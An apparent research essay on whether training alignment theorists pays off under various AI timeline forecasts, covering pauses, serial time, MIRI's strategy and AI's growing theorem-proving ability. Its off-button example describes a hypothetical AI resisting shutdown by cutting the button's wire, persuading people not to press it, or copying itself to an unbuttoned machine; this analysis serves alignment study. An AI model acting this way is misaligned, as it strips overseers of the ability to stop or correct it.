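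Nobody has measured how much training multiplies a theorist's output. In the discussion of Gleave, Ortega and McGowan's essay in favour of doctorates, one commenter suggested that a PhD might triple the quality of someone's research, because a few researchers produce most of the value. Tripling would justify five years of training if the median time to transformative AI is at least 3.2 years. In alignment theory the multiplier could be larger, since beginners contribute so little. A tenfold improvement would justify the training even with a median of a year and a half. But some of that improvement would come from experience alone, and the formula assumes that a person who starts work at once never gets any better. The trained theorist should instead be compared with someone who has spent the same five years learning on the job.

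Gleave and colleagues reason about dates more simply. They say it takes around five years to become a research lead, which looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years but much better if it is ten years away, because that leaves five years to contribute. The reader who distinguished "within ten years" from "in about ten years" concluded that people should start research as soon as possible. The distinction is correct, but it favours training. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, five years of training would take half the available time and the multiplier would be 2. With a half-life of ten years, the multiplier is 1.4, because AI might take twenty or thirty years.

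### Why the spread of dates matters more than the median

Few people think the yearly chance of transformative AI is constant, although assuming so simplifies the mathematics. Many think it will either arrive very soon or, if current methods turn out to be missing something, take a long time.

Suppose someone gives a 70% chance to a fast case with a median of one year and a 30% chance to a slow case with a median of 15 years. The overall median is about 1.65 years, which sounds hopeless for a doctoral student. Under a constant yearly chance, that median would give a multiplier of about 8. For the mixture, the multiplier is

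$$k = \frac{0.7\times 1 + 0.3\times 15}{0.7\times 1\times 2^{-5/1} + 0.3\times 15\times 2^{-5/15}} = \frac{5.2}{3.59} \approx 1.4.$$

The slow case is less likely, but it accounts for 4.5 of the 5.2 units in the numerator, or 87% of the useful years the person can expect. Five years of training leaves little or no useful time in the fast case, but takes up only about a fifth of the useful time in the slow case.

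Real forecasts differ in how likely they make a very late arrival. In August, Lifland gave a 50% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. With the same median and a constant yearly chance, the 90% mark would fall around the end of 2037. Kokotajlo's 90% mark was April 2030, close to what a constant chance implies. If a theorist stops being useful when the automated coder arrives, which is too pessimistic an assumption, Kokotajlo's median gives a multiplier of about 16, while a rough curve through Lifland's figures gives about 1.4 for someone who would work for forty years. The two medians were only a little over two years apart. Both forecasts are now out of date, but they show that two co-authors' forecasts can support opposite advice to a student, mostly because one of them gives a higher chance that AI will come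 very late.

This also affects the careers advice that whether to do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines. The adviser used a forecast that gave a 91% chance that AGI had not yet arrived and a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. The adviser divided 41 by 91 to estimate that a six-year delay would leave 45% of a career's value, so the training would have to slightly more than double a person's impact to make up for the delay. This method accounts for the chance that AI arrives before the training ends, but not for how much time is likely to be left if it doesn't. It therefore makes training look worse than it is whenever there is a substantial chance that AI arrives much later.

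The advice holds up for people with wide distributions over when transformative AI will arrive. Their multipliers are mostly between 1 and 2, and the difference between a good and a bad supervisor could easily matter more. The advice fails for someone who is confident that transformative AI will arrive within two years, because no plausible supervisor makes up for a factor of 32.

#### Whether a year counts for more if AI comes soon

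The calculation values a year's work equally whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, and many people who expect AI soon would object. If it arrives in 2028, a few people have very little time to influence it, and one more researcher in 2027 could matter a great deal. If it arrives in 2045, thousands of others will have worked on the problem by then.

Counting each year in the fast case ten times as heavily raises the multiplier in the example from 1.4 to about 3. A tenfold weight is within reason. If the same total good is available in both cases and is spread evenly over the years, each year in the fast case is worth fifteen times as much, because the fast case has a fifteenth as many years. The multiplier is then 3.8. Raising it above 10 would take a weight of about 65.

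The argument against slow training also depends on how much an untrained person could contribute in a year if transformative AI arrives soon. Work done in that case counts for more, but a beginner in alignment theory might spend most of 2027 learning the basics. The argument is much more persuasive for someone who could join an experimental team and contribute within months.

Theory could instead count for more in the slow case. Ryan Kidd, in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, thought that basic research might be critical if AGI came later than Kidd expected. If theory counts twice as much per year in the slow case, the multiplier only falls from 1.45 to 1.35, because that case already held most of the expected years. But Kidd also named intelligence explosions among the situations where basic research could be critical, so it isn't clear that theory matters more in the slow case.

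The formula also assumes that people never retire and that work done after the milestone is worthless. If people retire after forty years, the example's multiplier rises from 1.4 to about 1.6. If work after the milestone keeps some value, the multiplier falls towards 40/35, or about 1.14, which is the figure for five years of training in a forty-year career that AI never interrupts.

### What could make AI come late

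The case for training depends heavily on long timelines, so it needs a reason to expect them. One possible reason is a deliberate pause. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Christiano has since called for a pause. Mowshowitz points out that collective action by companies or governments would make timelines longer. But these calls are still far from an enforced pause. Chan and Huamani's article describes Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Amodei asked for restraint.

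Even a small chance of a pause can matter. Suppose someone expects AI to arrive in a median of one year if nobody slows it down, but sees a 10% chance of a slowdown that would raise the median to 15 years. Five years of training then has a multiplier of about 2, compared with 32 if there were no chance of a slowdown. A short pause would help much less. If companies stopped for a year and then resumed, a student midway through a doctorate would gain one year.

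AI progress could also stall without anyone deciding to slow it. Much of the progress has come from companies buying more chips every year, and their spending can't multiply indefinitely. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in both training compute and the human research workforce, which would slow progress, leaving aside any help from automation. If AI hasn't taken over alignment theory by the time that growth slows, the yearly chance that it will could drop and stay low for a long time. This would produce the kind of mixture in the example, with much of the probability in the next few years and a long tail after that.

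METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress, which makes a stall somewhat less likely. A stall is also less likely if AI is doing much of the work of improving AI, because progress then depends less on adding chips and people. But 30% for the slow case is still not extreme, especially when the milestone is handoff in alignment theory, where ideas are hard to check. The slow case would stop mattering only to someone very confident in the fast case, probably above 95%. At 95% the multiplier in the example is 2.7, which a good trainee might still reach.

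Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. For a whole research field, this implies that some people, but not all, should do doctorates. An individual student can't do both, but can choose a programme that lets them publish early or leave after two years with something useful.

### Waiting until the extra time is certain

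People who favour immediate work can reasonably reply that, if training is valuable mostly when AI comes late, a student could do something useful now and start training only once it becomes clear that AI is coming late. The student would have spent the remaining time working if AI came soon, and would have lost only a few years out of many if it didn't.

The arithmetic partly supports this reply. In the example with a 70% chance of the fast case, suppose that training doubles a person's yearly output. This exceeds the break-even multiplier of 1.4, so training is better than never training. But the best plan is to work untrained for about two years and then begin training if transformative AI hasn't arrived. Starting at once is better than waiting only if training makes a person at least 3.8 times as productive, or about 9 times if the slow case has only a 10% chance. A low break-even multiplier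 therefore shows that training is worth doing at some point, but not that it is worth starting now.

In this example, however, waiting two years is only about 4% better than starting immediately, while never training is about 30% worse than the best plan. The calculation also assumes that a person can start a doctorate in two years as easily as today. By then they may have a well-paid job or children and be out of practice at mathematics. A one-in-ten chance that someone who postpones training never starts would remove most of the advantage of waiting.

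It's also unlikely that anyone will ever be certain of having the extra time, so those who wait for certainty will probably wait until it's too late to be useful. In the same example, if three years pass without the milestone, the probability of the slow case rises from 30% to 75%, which still leaves a 25% chance that AI is about to arrive. A government might renew a pause one year at a time, in which case five years of training would never look safe.

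The main difficulty for the field as a whole is that nobody can produce theorists on demand. Suppose AI companies begin a three-year pause in January 2028 and want theorists to help decide whether it is safe to continue. Someone who began a two-year training in December 2026 is ready by the end of 2028 and can work through the last two years of the pause. Someone who waited for the announcement is ready in January 2030, with one year left. If the training takes five years, neither finishes before the pause ends. The prospect of a short pause is therefore a reason to start training early and to make it shorter. A full doctorate pays off only if the pause is long or AI progress stalls.

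More money during the pause wouldn't do much to speed up training. A company can buy more chips in a few months, but a student who starts in 2028 has as many failed ideas to work through as one who starts in 2026, and a sudden crowd of applicants would have to share the same few mentors. The first few theorists to be ready would also be far more useful than the hundredth. That strengthens the case for a small number of people starting now, even if most students with the same timelines would do better to wait.

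## Whether alignment needs theory that cannot be hurried

Some people would train alignment theorists whatever the forecasts imply, because they expect the methods that work on today's AI systems to fail on much more capable ones and think only better theory can solve that problem. Even if they are right, a student who starts now may not contribute in time. That depends on how long the theory takes to develop and whether more people would speed it up.

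### Serial time

The best-known argument that alignment theory is slow comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his example, aligning an AGI requires 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 fall into four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Soares calls calendar time that extra researchers can't shorten "serial time".

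Forty people could finish all of this in 25 years. Four of them would take one long piece each, and the other 36 would complete five short pieces each. Four thousand people would also need 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the forty would finish a year early. Anything that brings AGI forward by two years would make them finish a year late, even if it also completed all 900 years of parallel work immediately. Soares built the model to make this last point against researchers who justify speeding up AI by saying that their work helps alignment even more.

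The numbers are only illustrative. Soares thinks that many people can share the work of observing how existing systems behave, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He compares it to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks needed someone to withdraw for a few years and rework the basic ideas. Einstein took eight years to get from his first principle about gravity in 1907 to the finished equations in 1915, well short of 25 years. Soares reaches decades by supposing that a field may need several such reworkings in a row.

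Soares suspects that technical fields often form around subtly bad concepts. One generation builds a half-finished framework, and only people who grew up with it know it well enough to see what is wrong and are young enough to find a new angle. He sees this pattern in the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, even 25 years seems fast to him.

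With forty people already at work, a forty-first saves no time, but if the framework needs a generation of researchers raised on it, that is a reason to train people. That training also adds to the serial time. If each round takes five years of training and eight of research, three rounds take 39 years. Some of that time may already have passed, since MIRI made theory its main focus in 2013, but three rounds starting then would still end in 2052.

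These dates are weak evidence, because a few famous cases can't show how often new concepts need decades, or whether alignment is a field where they do. One of Soares's readers suggested listing important discoveries and studying how people made each one, which would be a much better test.

Suppose Soares is right, though, and AI is three years away. Neither training more theorists nor hiring existing ones can close a gap of 22 years; only more time would help. Someone who accepts the model therefore has a strong reason to want AI development slowed, but only a conditional reason to train theorists.

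The earlier example assumed a 70% chance of a fast case (median one year) and a 30% chance of a slow one (median 15 years). On those assumptions, the chance of getting 25 years before transformative AI is about 9%. If the theory takes 25 years of work and the person doing it has to train for five years first, they need 30 years, and the chance falls to 7.5%. Anyone convinced that theory takes decades can thus correctly say that five years of training only slightly reduces the chance of having enough time, though that chance was already small. Raising the probability of the slow case from 30% to 40% would increase the chance of getting 30 years from 7.5% to 10%, slightly more than the 9% chance without the training.

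### Researchers who go their own ways

Soares also claims that alignment researchers don't "stack". Quadrupling a team of skilled researchers doesn't let it finish in about a quarter of the time, because anyone with enough vision to lead usually pursues a new direction. Soares sees no synergy between the research of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and that of Paul Christiano, and says that later arrivals such as John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy don't speed up either of them. A leader may find one or two people who see things the same way, and might work twice as fast with their help and good support. Soares tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, and none succeeded.

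In his simplest version, every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years of study, so the answer would arrive 30 years after the first leader started, whether there were one leader or a thousand. A reader pointed out that this result depends heavily on the word "exactly". If each leader instead has the same chance of success every year, with an average wait of 30 years, the average wait for the first success among $n$ leaders is $30/n$ years. Ten leaders would take three years on average, the same as if their efforts had stacked perfectly.

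The truth is probably somewhere in between, with a minimum time before any approach can succeed. If the minimum is $s$ years and the average for one leader is still 30, the first success comes on average after

$$s + \frac{30-s}{n} \text{ years.}$$

With a minimum of ten years, one leader takes 30 years, ten take 12 and a hundred take 10.2.

The minimum time the research takes matters a great deal to a trainee. If AI arrives in ten years and there is no minimum, a leader who starts today has a 28% chance of succeeding in time, compared with 15% for one who trains for five years first. If the minimum is five years, the leader who starts today has an 18% chance and the trainee has no chance. These chances are calculated on the assumption that every approach would eventually work. Other readers thought most approaches would never work, which lowers all the chances but makes it more important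 to try many approaches.

If leaders really do go their own ways, each new one makes a fresh attempt, which is a decent reason to want more of them. But it isn't clear that training produces them. Soares writes about *finding* people with an intuition worth following, and thinks they are rare. A mentor can teach a student to look for the copper wire in the off-button problem, but an able student without a new direction of their own is still a helper, and Soares thinks a helper can at best make a leader twice as fast.

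Geoffrey Irving, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and others launched the organisation Resolution in June 2026, betting that different lines of alignment theory can help one another. One of its examples is debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can catch their errors. Game theory might show that debate is safe once the systems settle into stable strategies, but that result would be useless if ordinary training never led them to such strategies. Whether it does is a question for learning theory. Groups that swap ideas every six months would have about six chances to notice such connections in three years. Resolution therefore wants to put many of its researchers in one building, and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It's too early to tell whether the lines of theory will help one another as it hopes.

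Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites applications from theorists who agree that alignment has to move quickly, but the organisation doesn't currently plan to take on people who need substantial mentorship. Its founders worry that this could harm younger researchers, and they say that healthy sciences depend on contact between generations. Evidently, even a well-funded organisation that considers theory urgent may leave the slow training of theorists to others.

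### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI responded to its own pessimism by trying to slow AI down. After theoretical work that began in 2013, it turned to more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020. At the end of that period, Soares wrote that the new push had "largely failed". In January 2024, MIRI made policy and communications its priority. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time unless policy gave the field more time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described growing hope for agreements between governments to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time".

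MIRI did this when its researchers expected AGI later than many forecasters do now. In an autumn 2023 poll, their median estimate was nine years away and their mean was 14.6. Someone who began a five-year doctorate then could have expected about four years of research between finishing it and the median date. MIRI's pessimism therefore owed at least as much to how far the field had to go as to short timelines. MIRI thought that people understood vastly less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than they would need to, and that most researchers were not working on the core difficulties.

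Even if MIRI got its extra time, trainees might not be the ones to use it. Soares and Yudkowsky think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by running human minds on computers, and let those smarter people work out alignment. A doctorate in alignment theory looks like poor preparation for that plan, even if AI development paused for decades.

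One MIRI staff member added a dissenting note to the announcement, arguing that MIRI had most to offer through research in the medium to long term, and that its experience with theory could help build frameworks for safety standards. A reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

MIRI has since gone further in the same direction. Its *Research* page now describes alignment research as "a fairly small part" of what it does, and its focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. MIRI's June update, *Announcing* (2026), lists six new papers from the same governance team and points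 to a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance.

This history is more relevant to slowing AI than to training theorists. People whose own research programmes stalled have good reason to call the problem hard, but they may also have picked the wrong programmes. People can also want a slowdown without giving up on theory. Irving, who runs an organisation built around theory, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that individual companies should pause under certain conditions and move staff to alignment.

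### A later problem for theory to solve

David Manheim, who wrote a defence of mathematical alignment research in 2023, thinks it is premature to abandon theory because of short timelines. Much of his case depends on a gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. If some mix of practical alignment methods, limits on use and human oversight can keep the first human-level systems manageable, he thinks this could last for a decade, or optimistically two. Superintelligence would then pose a different problem, which the same methods might not solve, and theory developed in the meantime could be invaluable.

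A mathematician who replied to Manheim imagined alignment problems arriving in waves, where solving one only gives people the chance to face the next. When physicists began to study very small things, their everyday intuitions failed and they had to rely on abstract mathematics. The mathematician argued that something similar could happen by the fourth or fifth wave, and that it would be foolish to reach it with nothing prepared.

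If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2027 and stayed manageable for ten years, someone who began a five-year training in December 2026 would have six years to work before that period ended. That is too short for research that takes 25 years, so Manheim's case is strongest if theory is important but not as slow as Soares fears. His case also requires AI to stay near human level for years. If AI systems speed up AI research as much as the AI Futures Project expects, only a deliberate limit would keep AI near that level for so long. Human-level AI could also do some of the theory itself throughout this period.

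Manheim also argues that foundational work already helps practical researchers. People worried early on about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Manheim connects this to later experiments on "goal misgeneralization", in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Critics answered that the early work was conceptual and contained little mathematics, so it isn't evidence about whether mathematics will help. That's a fair objection to calling the work "mathematical", but conceptual work is alignment theory too. A bigger limitation is that a few useful early ideas don't show that people need years of training to come up with the next one.

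### Whether experiments could be enough

Many researchers expect AI to improve in small enough steps that people can learn from each one. They would align systems slightly more capable than humans, use those systems to help align the next ones, and try to keep alignment ahead of capabilities. On this view, nobody needs a complete theory before superintelligence arrives.

*PSA*, a June 2026 post with the subtitle "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment", started a long argument about whether alignment needs theory that cannot be hurried. One commenter thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because companies had built very capable AI without understanding intelligence, mostly by adding data and computing power and seeing what worked. The commenter thought people could develop alignment the same way, by asking narrow questions such as whether a model's written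 reasoning reveals that the model is going wrong.

Another commenter claimed that almost every new science since the eighteenth century grew out of trial and error with a narrow understanding, and that grand theories usually came later. Opponents cited general relativity and stealth aircraft as counterexamples. One of them said that calculated shapes made a plane 1,000 to 10,000 times less visible to radar, while special materials made it only about ten times less visible.

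Before anyone had built a working nuclear reactor, physicists knew that if each splitting atom set off more than one other on average, the reaction would grow exponentially. They couldn't calculate from first principles how much uranium this would take, so between 1939 and 1941 they built experimental piles and took measurements. They had only a little theory, but it was enough to identify the number to watch. Alignment researchers have no agreed number to watch, so when an experiment goes well, they can't yet be sure that its conditions were anywhere near dangerous ones.

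Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. One commenter on *PSA* argued that testing whether a superintelligence is aligned requires building it, and that everyone dies if it is misaligned. The commenter preferred theory without experiments, while admitting that it has a poor record. Supporters of experiments answer that weaker systems will fail first and give warning, but the warning helps only if stronger systems fail in similar ways.

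Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He doubts that watching them break would show anyone how to replace them, so he thinks people should do as much of the thinking as possible in advance. But his theoretical programme at the Alignment Research Center has a much shorter timescale than Soares's. He gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete, and thinks that if it is going to fail, the researchers may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

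If Christiano is right, theory can be necessary and still fairly quick to develop, but that is little use to someone who needs five years to learn how to do it. If Soares is right, the theory may take longer than anyone is likely to have. If there is a 25% chance that alignment needs new theory and a 7.5% chance of having 30 years to develop it, the chance of both is about 2%. The two figures come from different people's assumptions and may not be independent, but they show why "theory is necessary" is a weak reason to train someone. A trainee is most likely to contribute in a case between these two positions, where the theory takes perhaps five or ten years and AI comes late enough to allow it.

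People might also need theory in a more modest sense, as grounds for confidence that a system is safe. Resolution doubts that the experimental programmes at AI companies can justify such confidence about a superintelligence before it exists. It hopes to prove, among other things, that under stated assumptions, and with enough training time and data, a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. A company might build a safe system without such a proof, but a government deciding whether to end a pause would have much more use for one, and would need people who could judge whether the proof's assumptions were reasonable.

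### Theory without feedback

Nora Ammann, the co-founder of PIBBSS, argued in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS* that it is hard to tell from theory alone what to work on next, or whether one is making progress at all. This problem would remain even if AI were fifty years away. She is enthusiastic about theory and wouldn't dismiss a project just because it has no contact with real systems yet, but she thinks such projects advance by finding a way to make testable predictions about a real system or to guide the design of one. She also favoured having roughly 10–15% of PIBBSS fellows do experimental machine learning, partly because those fellows improve the discussions.

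Adam Scholl asked in the same thread whether Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industry around them. Carnot's work supports Teixeira's view, since people had been running steam engines for about a century when Carnot worked out the limits of heat engines. Alignment theorists have no superintelligence to study, but they do have AI systems far more capable than any that existed when MIRI began its theoretical work, so Ammann's advice is easier to follow now than it was then.

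Her point is an especially serious problem for slow training, because much of what a student gets from a mentor is judgment, which is only as good as the feedback that formed it. A student can check a mentor's counterexample to a proposal for the off-button problem, but if the mentor says that one research direction is more promising than another, neither of them may learn for decades whether that was true. If leading researchers all head in different directions, as Soares says, they probably don't share a reliable sense of which directions are good. A student could spend five years with one of them and become very good at finding flaws, but pick up little more than a guess about what to work on. Regular contact with experiments would be an easy precaution, because it would give the student something to fall back on if the guess turned out to be wrong.

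## How much theoretical alignment work AI systems can do

A student who starts training now will also have to compete with AI systems, which may do a theorist's work better before the training ends. A theorist has to prove theorems, find definitions worth proving theorems about, and judge whether the results say anything about real AI systems. AI systems have overtaken almost everyone at the first task but are much less reliable at the other two.

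### Three tasks in the off-button problem

In the off-button problem, a system scores 10 for finishing its task, and its designers award it $c$ points if someone switches it off. If $p$ is the probability that this happens, its expected score is

$$10(1-p) + cp = 10 + (c-10)p.$$

Any award other than 10 gives the system a reason to change $p$, and an award of exactly 10 leaves the button's copper wire unprotected. So no fixed award makes the system keep its button working without also making it push people to press the button. Once someone has stated this small theorem, proving it is easy for a person and trivial for an AI system.

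Finding a better definition is harder. A designer might decide that the award solves only half the problem, and define $q$ as the probability that pressing the button would stop the system. The designer keeps the award at 10 and subtracts $1-q$ points from the score. Pulling out the wire now loses the system a full point, so it leaves the wire alone unless the copper is worth more than that. But suppose the system can do its task slightly better by running a copy of itself on a second computer. The button still stops the original, so $q$ stays at 1 and the system loses no points, but the copy has no button. To fix the definition, someone has to notice that "the system" may now be more than one machine.

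Even a definition that dealt with copies might not apply to anything a company builds. The argument works only if the system values being switched off at exactly 10. Companies reward behaviour during training rather than writing goals into their AI systems, and the resulting system's goals, if it has any, match the intended ones only roughly. A system that valued being switched off at 9.9, and saw a 30% chance of it, would gain 0.03 points by talking people out of pressing the button. It would incur no penalty, because the button would still work. A theorist has to judge, without a proof to settle it, whether this makes the result worthless or shows how precise training would have to be.

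### Proving theorems

AI models were proving decades-old conjectures almost every week in the summer of 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote afterwards that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again.

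Two months later an AI system proved a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis that had been open for 18 years. They had proposed that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof by the third day of its run. People posed the question, built the system and studied the answer. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have read and understood the proof, and that it has also been certified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

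The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out, was proved the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof jointly to Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody has to read either version to know that the theorem is true, because Lean has checked it.

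In all of these cases, mathematicians had long before stated the problem precisely and agreed that it was the right one. Alignment theorists rarely have such a problem to start from. Lean would accept a correct theorem about $q$ even if the definitions left out a second computer, because it only checks whether the conclusion follows from the definitions.

These results still matter to a student, because anyone who spends five years mainly learning to prove things will be competing with AI where it is strongest. In September, the mathematician Ken Ono told a room of students and professors at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists. The audience was angry, and Ono had a stake in the prediction because he had left academia for an AI startup. But he may well be right about people whose only skill is proving other people's conjectures.

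### Finding the right definition

AI can help find flaws in a definition if someone has described the situation formally, but the hard step is noticing what the description leaves out. A program given a description of the button, the wire and the second computer could try every combination of actions and find that making a copy gets round the penalty. It would not find this if the description included only one machine, however long it searched.

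AI agents do get stuck in one way of looking at a problem. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at quite different scores, even with a lot of extra computing. Each run seems to stay within a small region of possible solutions, which Papailiopoulos calls an "idea basin". The remedy is to periodically copy the agent into several branches that keep its files but start with an empty conversation, then continue from the highest-scoring branch after a fixed time. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this improved the average score by 66% over a single run and by 44% over the best of several separate runs, for the same amount of computing.

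A fresh start might well help an agent that had overlooked the copper wire. But the method needs a score to choose the best branch, and nobody knows how to score definitions of "lets people switch it off". Counting how many attempted counterexamples each definition had survived would be better than nothing, but the award of 10 would score very well until somebody thought of the wire.

Machine learning offers a rough test of whether AI can invent a new approach. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. In the paper's method, an AI model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Fable 5's method achieved none of the paper's gains. GPT-5.6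 Sol's method achieved 15% of them, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seemed to copy earlier methods.

Most human researchers would probably fail this test too, because passing it means matching an idea that someone has already picked out as a success. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper also fell short of it, so lack of originality can't be the whole explanation. However, the agents could measure their progress after every experiment, which isn't possible for someone looking for a new definition in alignment theory.

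Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, which fits this pattern. They point out that most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, so fast progress on those tests may not carry over to the rest of research. The gap probably comes from how companies train models. A company can have a model attempt a million proofs and reward it whenever Lean accepts one, but it has no comparable program for judging definitions. The AI-written papers that reviewers rejected came from CRUX, Kapoor and colleagues' project for testing AI on long, messy tasks.

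Other AI-written work has done better. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that chooses an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The paper was competent, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so reviewers didn't have to find it important.

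### Judging whether a result matters

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, which calls for more judgment than most benchmarks do. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the output against the requirements an employee would have to meet. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and an employee who handed in work of that standard would have had to redo it.

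In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had mistaken a feature of its own set-up for a fact about AI systems. Theorists have to avoid a similar mistake, which a beginner might make with a theorem about a one-machine world. More generally, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

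Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious weakness in a theorist, who spends much of their time deciding which ideas to drop.

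Scores are improving quickly for at least one company, Anthropic, whose best result rose by 17 points between two rounds that Epoch published less than a month apart. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. The tasks that models failed in November are therefore a poor basis for a student's career plans. But the last few requirements may be much harder than the others, and Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the job.

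Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar weakness in political economy when they compared proposals from AI models with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A newly trained researcher would probably fail this test too. Hall and Myers also mention contrary analyses, according to which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

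Both findings could be right. AI companies can train models to make good guesses about which experiments will work, because running an experiment shows whether the guess was right. But it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and in alignment theory it may stay unclear until someone builds the system the theory was about.

### Handing alignment research over to AI

AI has made the most progress in the parts of alignment research where results can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that try to fix one fault in a model at a time, such as deceiving or flattering people. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a training method and trains the model for about 30 minutes, aiming to raise its scores on several safety benchmarks without making it less capable. The researchers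 tested the agents on ten kinds of fault. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

Eight hours is not long for a researcher, and a task with a benchmark suits an agent that can keep trying variations. Even so, agents that gain nothing from experienced people's ideas are a bad sign for anyone planning a career in this sort of work. People who argue against slow training often recommend experimental research because newcomers can contribute to it sooner. But if AI takes over the measurable parts of alignment first, it may also make those newcomers redundant sooner, and theory could be one of the last parts where human work is useful.

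Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can measure. They contrast these with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Someone working on that problem has to decide what would count as success, and an agent can't do this by raising a benchmark score.

Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is trying to make AI better at this kind of work. MATS's description of his project calls such tasks "conceptual", meaning that they are hard to verify and have no clear right answer, but people can still make progress on them through argument. The project's main subjects include theoretical alignment, decision theory and broad questions of AI safety strategy. Oesterheld expects AI to do most important work soon, and he worries that AI companies' current training won't improve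 conceptual reasoning much, and might even worsen it by teaching models to agree with whoever is asking.

His group, which has done much of this work with Anthropic, builds sets of conceptual problems and tests whether new training methods make models better at them. People trained in theory will stay useful for longer if he is right about ordinary training, but AI will catch up with them sooner if his project succeeds. In the meantime, the project needs people with research judgment, since MATS says that building the problem sets takes conceptual reasoning. The main risk is that a model trained on people's verdicts will learn which arguments persuade them rather than which are correct.

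### What automation does to the value of training

Better AI brings forward the date when human theorists stop being useful, but it also makes each theorist more productive until then. Suppose AI multiplies a trained theorist's yearly output by $g$ and an untrained person's by $h$. With the same chance of reaching that date every year, a median of $M$ years and a training of $T$ years, the break-even multiplier becomes

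$$k = \frac{h}{g}\,2^{T/M},$$

where $k$ is how many times as productive the trained person would have to be if neither had any help from AI.

If AI helps trained and untrained theorists equally, the extra productivity cancels out, and only the earlier date affects the student's choice. If better AI cuts the median timeline from five years to three, the multiplier needed to justify five years of training rises from 2 to 3.2. AI would have to help the trained theorist 1.6 times as much as the untrained one to bring that multiplier back to 2.

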